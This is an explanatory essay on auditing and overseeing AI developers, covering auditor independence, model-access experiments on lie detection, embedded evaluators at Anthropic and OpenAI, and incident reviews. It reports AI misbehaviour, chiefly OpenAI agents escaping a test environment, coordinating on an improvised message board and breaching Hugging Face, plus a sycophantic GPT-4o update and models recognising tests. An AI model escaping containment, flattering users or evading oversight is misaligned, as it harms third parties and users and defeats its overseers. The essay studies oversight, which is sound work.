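Schuett's most serious concession is that senior managers can capture the internal audit department. Even if the organisation chart shows auditors reporting to the board, executives often find informal ways to influence them. Without changing the reporting line, the lender's chief executive could praise "constructive" auditors, delay the data that others request, or let it be known that the next head of compliance will come from the audit team. Schuett therefore regards external auditors as an important complement to internal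 ones, and says regulators should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

The evidence for Schuett's proposal is indirect because, as of 2024, he could find no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function to study. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but careful companies may be more likely to set up audit departments, just as safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification.

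Auditors in an independent department would have been freer to report Anthropic's classifier gap, but they would not necessarily have found it any sooner, because they might have been no more likely to think of checking the contractor platforms.

### In-house, mixed and outsourced audit teams

An organisation can use its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues, who proposed the three levels of audit, treat this as one of the main choices in designing an audit function.

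In-house auditors know the company's systems. At the lender, they would know that the phone app came from a different contractor and that its logs are unreliable. They can also ask questions all year. But their promotions depend on the company, and they may have worked for years alongside the people they audit.

An outside firm can supply specialists whom the lender could not keep busy full-time, such as people who know how to attack a language model. It is less independent than it might appear, because a firm that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to please the client. If the executive who runs the assistant chooses the firm, a salaried audit department that reports to the board may be more independent.

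A mixed team probably suits the lender best. Its own head of audit could choose what to examine and keep the list of systems, then bring in specialists to test the model. The board's audit committee should appoint the specialists and approve their fee. It could also give them one non-renewable three-year contract, so that the hope of renewal doesn't influence their findings, though their successors would then have to learn the lender's systems from the beginning.

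None of these arrangements gives the auditors access to the supplier's model. The lender rents the model, so even its own staff have only black-box access, meaning they see only its inputs and outputs. To find out how the supplier trained it, they need a contractual right to that information.

### The Gujarat experiment on auditors' incentives

The best experimental evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own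 auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the system over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would pass.

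Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report. If the other seven were all over the limit, as the auditors reported, then so were 52 of the 93. A clean report should therefore have lowered an official's estimate of the chance of a violation only slightly, from 59 to 56 per cent.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. If that reduction applied to the 52 false reports, about ten would remain, and a clean report would be wrong about 20 per cent of the time instead of 56. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

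The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This matters for the case for auditing because the workplace safety studies left it unclear whether certification made anyone safer. Random assignment in Gujarat rules out the explanation that cleaner plants chose better auditors.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A hypothetical example shows how the changes could work. Suppose an audit firm expects $300,000 of future work from the lender and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it if it reports serious violations. Reporting honestly then costs the firm $120,000 on average. If being caught in a false report would cost it $1 million, lying pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 12 per cent. Repeating one audit in five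 would raise that chance to 20 per cent, if the repeat always revealed the lie. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove the $120,000 cost of honesty, so even a small chance of being caught would make lying unprofitable on average.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The reforms would also work well for the lender's rule on loan terms. A second team could reread a random sample of the stored conversations and compare the fees with the price list. This would be easier than checking a chimney, whose smoke may have changed by the time the technician arrives.

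Repeat checks would work less well for discouragement, because the lender's two reviewers often disagreed about it even though both were trying to be honest. A repeat check could not distinguish an auditor who hid violations from one who had a different idea of discouragement. If the lender paid bonuses for agreeing with the second team, auditors might learn to predict that team's opinions instead of giving their own.

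Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI because it requires a pool of auditors who can replace one another, and few organisations can assess the most capable models. Gujarat also had a numerical limit for particulates. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardised claims about losing control of their systems that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" such risks.

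Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that exceeded the limit, so plants had a reason to clean up once auditors began reporting truthfully. An evaluator invited by an AI developer is not backed by such a power. More honest reports might still change the developer's behaviour, through its board, its customers or bad publicity, but the experiment did not test that.

### What access to a model's internals adds

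Even an honest auditor may need to see more than a model's answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran an experiment in which the access needed depended on the question the auditor was trying to answer. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large its network was.

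A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the final answer. At higher levels, it also saw how strongly the model favoured that answer, and then the intermediate numbers in the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the answer. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times.

The study tested the auditors on three tasks. In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A dishonest lender might do this by showing an auditor the approval that its credit-scoring tool gave a similar applicant. The last task was to detect lies by four language models.

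For manipulation and lies, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more queries or transcripts | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Cuts the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network is large enough | Cuts the error by 1 to 3 points |
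| Detect manipulated answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, mainly when the auditor can see internals | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detect lies | Adds 0.17 to the score without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | The hidden layer nearest the answer adds 0.13, and each further layer at most 0.01 |

The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues also found that larger auditing networks helped here, but this may partly reflect their method, since a human auditor could simply subtract one average from the other.

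In the manipulation task, an auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Each false answer was one the model had really given to a different input, so the auditor could not detect the manipulation from the answer alone. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped because that layer still contained information about which input the model had processed. The average of 0.69 includes auditors with very few queries, so an auditor with many queries would do better.

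In detecting lies, data and access to a model's hidden layers could partly substitute for each other. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and access to the hidden layer scored 0.98.

These lie detectors were much worse at recognising new kinds of lie. With the most training data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67 on others, so an auditor who reported only the first score would badly mislead a board. For one kind, in which a model deliberately gives a different answer because a user has harmful intentions, the detectors for two of the models performed close to chance. More training data sometimes made the detectors worse at recognising new kinds of lie, probably because they learned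 details specific to the old ones.

The fairness and manipulation tests used more than 3,000 small classifiers that the researchers trained on artificial data with five input features. The rankings are probably a better guide than the exact figures. Goyal and colleagues point out that a developer could also try to fake the hidden layers, although this would be harder than faking an answer.

The lender's auditors can therefore do a great deal without seeing inside the model, provided they can trust the records. If they suspect that someone is altering the records, they need either access to the model's internals or another source, such as the web server's own copy of the conversations.

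### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a frontier model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

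Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had received employee-like access. Anthropic has given the six team members company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require redactions.

Anthropic states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. METR meets the financial part of this standard unusually well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six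 months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from Anthropic.

METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access. An evaluator whose standing depends on access has a reason to avoid displeasing the company that grants it, even if the company doesn't pay it. Gujarat combined central payment of auditors with random assignment, so a plant could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and could presumably choose another evaluator next year.

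The first major result came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster improvement leaves less time to test models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

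Readers can check little of this themselves. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

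In an earlier review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report under weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the report, so their review probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. Evaluators who see more confidential information will tend to write reports with more redactions, unless the company becomes willing to publish that information.

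Access to the private version of the Risk Report did reveal something that outside readers could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

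The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Only someone with both the public and internal versions can catch such an omission. This also suggests that Cotra's objection has limits, because an evaluator can check at least some of a company's claims against its internal estimates, even when there is no agreed way to measure the underlying risk.

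METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding is better evidence of independence than a statement of principles. Letting a second evaluator examine the same evidence and reach its own conclusion would be better still. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

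### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 showed how little outsiders can cover under narrow terms. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

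An investigation of 18 eight-hour days amounts to 144 hours of work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours, and the ethics audit at AstraZeneca took about 2,000. Investigators can still answer a well-chosen question in 144 hours, but they have little time to find out whether they are asking the wrong questions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a broader arrangement covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement also includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

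Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or OpenAI's control over them. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on testing methods to prevent such behaviour, so it knows the subject well but may find it harder to conclude that the earlier work missed something.

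According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is a good use of outsiders' time, because an ordinary audit would confirm that OpenAI had run its tests without checking whether they measure the right thing.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet that pledge. The difference between employee-level access and an agreed scope matters most for problems that nobody suspects. An assessor with an agreed scope can ask to widen it after noticing something odd, but may never notice a problem that lies outside it. Anthropic's contractor platforms,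 for example, would have fallen outside most scopes drafted in 2025.

Apollo obtained the modest but valuable right to explain publicly what conditions and limits applied to its work. If a report states that OpenAI refused access to a set of logs, readers know to be suspicious of a clean finding about those logs. Without that statement, they could easily mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that nothing was wrong.

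Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. The lender could claim that its AI system misstates a loan term in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations and that its log contains every conversation. An outside team could test both claims and would know if it had disproved either one.

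### Commitment 8 and the Illinois audit law

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them. Public rules can make these arrangements more durable, although the European rules rely heavily on internal audit.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should assign clear responsibility for managing severe risks, including responsibility for assurance. The code gives a chief audit executive as an example of who could be responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent, and by outside assurance where appropriate. The assurance goes to the board or another suitable independent body.

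This is close to Schuett's proposal and has the same weakness. The developer appoints the auditors and largely decides how much outside help is appropriate. Commitment 8 lets the auditors report to the board but gives them no right to publish, so a board that prefers not to act can keep their findings private.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Scope | Who may redact | Who may publish |
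|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section | The Risk Report only | Anthropic, any part | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the November assessment | METR, with no veto |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Seven questions agreed beforehand | OpenAI, any non-public information | METR, subject to redactions |
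| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Agreed between OpenAI and each assessor | OpenAI, confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI may request a delay |
| Commitment 8 of the EU code | Largely the developer's choice | No public audit report is required | The auditors have no right to publish and report to the board |

Illinois has gone further than the EU code by making outside audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

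Gujarat's old audit system was also compulsory and annual, and its auditors worked for outside firms, but they missed most of the violations because each plant chose and paid its own auditor. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, the state could guard against the same result by having a second team repeat a random part of each audit. It could afford to do this for every developer every year because there are only a handful.

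## Management review: from findings to decisions

An honest auditor with full access can tell the lender that its assistant misquotes fees, but somebody else has to switch the assistant off, pay for the repair and write to the customers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management makes the big decisions in the management review.

A management review produces no new evidence about how an AI system behaves. If the lender's executives review a report about 30,000 clean conversations, they will know no more about the assistant than the people who wrote the report. They can notice that the report leaves out the phone app and order another test, but then the testers supply the evidence. The minutes can prove that managers considered a finding and acted on it, but not that the finding was right or that the action worked.

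Proving even this much is useful, because in several well-documented failures somebody inside the organisation noticed the problem well before managers stopped it.

### From detection to a confirmed correction

Suppose a supplier's update makes the lender's assistant misstate a loan term in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Someone has to detect the errors and escalate them to a person with the power to stop the assistant. That person has to decide what to do, engineers have to make the correction, and someone has to check that it worked. Each step can leave a record that proves it was done, and also a weaker record that people often accept instead.

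| Step | A record that proves it | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A dated alert or complaint, with the conversations attached | A chart of average accuracy |
| Escalation | A message to a named person who can stop the assistant, and that person's reply | An entry in a log that nobody has to read |
| Decision | Minutes with the evidence, the options, the reasons and any objections | Minutes with the word "noted" |
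| Correction | The change itself, in the release log | A closed ticket |
| Check of the correction | Fresh test results for the corrected version | An engineer's assurance that the fault is gone |

People carry out escalation, decision and correction, so ordinary records can show whether these steps happened. Detection and the final check depend on how the assistant behaves, so they require tests or real conversations. It is easy to sample too few conversations in the final check. Even if the correction did nothing, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors 95 per cent of the time. The lender would need about 3,000 conversations without an error to show that the error rate had fallen below 1 in 1,000.

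Auditors who want to know whether findings reach managers should start with the alerts and complaints and trace them forward, because the minutes show only the findings that did. Suppose the assistant's monitor raised 200 serious alerts last year and 20 of them never reached anyone who could act. If the auditors trace 20 alerts chosen at random, they have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the lost ones. Samples this small are much less effective for finding rare errors in a million conversations.

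### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test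 for sycophancy.

OpenAI's decision-makers weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the model because trial users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". An auditor applying a rule that managers must consider all the evidence could still have found that the decision conformed.

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

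Before managers let a good result override a doubt, they should ask how often a bad system would get the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of harmful updates and 10 per cent of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If a user trial passes 90 per cent of good updates and 80 per cent of harmful ones, a pass lowers that chance only to 37 per cent. If the trial passed just 20 per cent of harmful updates, a pass would lower it to 13 per cent.

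OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. This was much easier than repairing the new version because the earlier one was ready to use.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It planned to let some users opt in to an early trial, and promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. An auditor could check the commitment on blocking by listing the launches that testers had doubts about and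 finding out what happened to each. But OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so managers can still overrule them without clearly breaking the commitment.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during security evaluations. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The table combines the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the June alert reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

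| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or see its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
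| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents' activity | The security team opened an incident, made repairs, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and the next day it linked its agents to the breach |

Agents had regained internet access by 8 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the height of the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

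In May, one team detected the problem, but what it knew did not reach the leaders who needed it. In June, responders traced the alert to the agents and chose to let them continue. In July, the team repaired the damaged service without knowing why the damage mattered. In ISO's terms, the repair was a correction but not a corrective action, because the agents were still trying to get out and soon succeeded.

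OpenAI says its usual monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. Extending them to these evaluations is sensible, but an extra alert might have achieved little under the old procedures, because people had already seen three warnings and the evaluations had continued.

A scheduled management review would probably have come too late. The worst period began 14 days after the June alert. A quarterly meeting has about a 15 per cent chance of falling in any given fortnight, and someone would also have had to put the alert on the agenda. Decisions about a running system need someone on duty who has the authority to stop it. The scheduled review can then examine whether that person made good decisions.

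OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied in June, the staff on duty would have been expected to stop the evaluation if the alert counted as severe, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule also lets auditors compare the time the alert arrived with the time the run stopped.

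*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in its technical report. The wording affects what the company has to fix. "Should have" implies that somebody failed to do something the company expected of them, so an auditor can ask what that was and whether it is now a written rule.

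Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the staff's response to earlier warnings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, after staff had let those warnings pass.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system". Its central calculation was simple arithmetic that gave the same answer every time, so the case shows what can go wrong in an organisation even when there is no doubt about how its system behaves.

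Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was $26,000, or $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. The system would calculate that they had failed to report $1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, and charge them with a debt unless they could prove otherwise. The payslips they needed could be five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

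Anyone could find this error by hand, and officials did so before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, reproduces their warnings. The Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, proposed the averaging. In November 2014, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised colleagues that the method "does not accord with legislation". In December, one of that department's lawyers wrote that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. Nobody passed these warnings to the Department of Human Services before Christmas.

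*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview from the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The warning did reach ministers in February 2015, in a paper stating that the scheme would need a change in the law. The Minister for Social Services signed it, agreeing that the two departments should work on that change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it later that month.

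An early draft of the proposal included a checklist. Somebody had answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the scheme needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a lawyer in the department about either answer. A reviewer who checked only that the form was complete would not have noticed a problem.

The committee's ministers had little chance of noticing what was missing. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single department's budget submission, and the committee met almost constantly for six to eight weeks, often for four to six hours at a time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers had to rely on the papers. Their reliance is understandable, but clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 offers a simple remedy by requiring reviewers to check what became of actions from earlier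 reviews. In February, a minister had agreed to work on a change in the law. A list of unfinished actions would have prompted someone to ask in March why the change was no longer necessary.

The two inquiries disagree about what officials believed at that point. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the averaging had been removed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official at Human Services had misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not use it. If so, Social Services accepted a promise to remove the averaging without checking that anyone had done so. Looking at a single debt calculation would have shown Social Services that the averaging was still there. More testing of the arithmetic would not have helped Human Services, which already knew what the system did.

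Later warnings failed too:

- **The Ombudsman's investigation.** In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first gave him only a new legal opinion in the scheme's favour. When he pressed, officials handed over the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.
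- **Tribunal rulings.** Tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department dealt with those individual debts and went on using averaging for everyone else.
- **Outside lawyers.** In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised, and nobody acted on it.

The Australian government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone was not enough to prove a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts 220,439 reviews of welfare recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent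 by the beginning of 2017, so about four in five reviews came after that point.

Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations would create the records that were missing. It recommended that departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, and that the checklist make clear who is giving what advice. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should have it finalised or document why they haven't. Important tribunal rulings should reach senior officials, and the Ombudsman should log communications with the department it is investigating. In February 2026, the government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers.

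These records make it harder to lose a warning by accident, but they offer less protection against people who intend to hide one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. An official willing to mislead the Ombudsman could also write a misleading log entry, though the deception would be easier to prove afterwards.

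### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, specifies in unusual detail who makes which decisions about catastrophic risks. The company's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and releasing models.

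They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust are normally only informed, but both must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything its competitors are doing.

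Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, correct confirmed breaches, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of the reports, including unfounded ones, and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

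At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report. This may be one of the policy's better safeguards, since an engineer who knows about a weakness can check whether the report mentions it. It works only if such an engineer is among the readers and notices the omission.

The policy covers escalation and decisions well but gives less detail on checking whether corrections work. It does not expressly require anyone to test a correction after a confirmed breach, although each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the previous report.

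Anthropic reviews its own implementation "regularly", but its policy doesn't state an interval or require the reviewers to be independent. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside reviewers can therefore confirm that experts drafted the report, colleagues criticised it, two people approved it and the board received it. These checks could still miss an omission like the one in Anthropic's February report, which overlooked a safeguard that was switched off.

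Outside experts can also review the substance of a Risk Report, and METR has reviewed some sections. But the policy requires a full outside review only if the report both covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one.

The policy has also become harder to audit in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company has instead promised to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to delay development in certain situations that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would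 set the pace. That may be right, but an auditor can check a fixed list of safeguards more easily than a judgement about benefits and risks.

### Who should decide

The chief executive who approves a Risk Report also runs the company that earns money from the models. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints that people have broken it. If a complaint concerns a decision the officer approved, the officer has a reason to find it unfounded.

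The case for leaving decisions with the people who run the organisation is still strong, because they can stop a product, pay for repairs and answer to courts and customers. An outsider who could veto products but was not responsible for the results might block useful ones, since nobody would blame the outsider for the lost benefits. Robodebt also shows the danger of dividing responsibility. Ministers relied on departments, one department relied on another's assurances, and the public relied on an Ombudsman whom officials had misled. A single person who had to sign a statement that the scheme was lawful might have asked for the legal advice.

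But responsibility doesn't guarantee good judgement when the decision-maker wants a particular answer. Officials had promised the government that Robodebt, which depended on automation, would save more than A$1 billion. Even professional advisers can give way to this pressure. Neilson (2023) writes in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the Royal Commission found the legal teams of both departments "compromised". At Meta, the responsible departments had approved rules that allowed its chatbots to flirt with children.

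A reasonable compromise is to leave the final decision with management but take away its control over the information and emergency stops. At the lender, the head of consumer loans would still decide whether to return the assistant to service after a fault. The compliance officer could take it out of service without asking permission and send any objection to the board in full. The audit department would choose which alerts to trace and confirm that corrections had worked.

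The person who can stop the assistant must also be safe from blame for false alarms. Suppose a needless pause costs the lender $10,000, while leaving a real fault in place costs $200,000. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5 per cent. But if the lender reprimands the compliance officer for every needless pause and nobody notices when a fault runs for another day, the officer will wait until they are almost certain there is a fault. The lender's auditors could check for this by comparing how sure people were of a fault when they paused the assistant with how sure they were when they let it run.

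The lender could not pause for every alert, because its monitor can raise 1,250 false alarms for each real violation. It would need a reviewer to check each alert first and a written rule for which alerts count as severe. Managers should approve that rule before they know which product it will stop.
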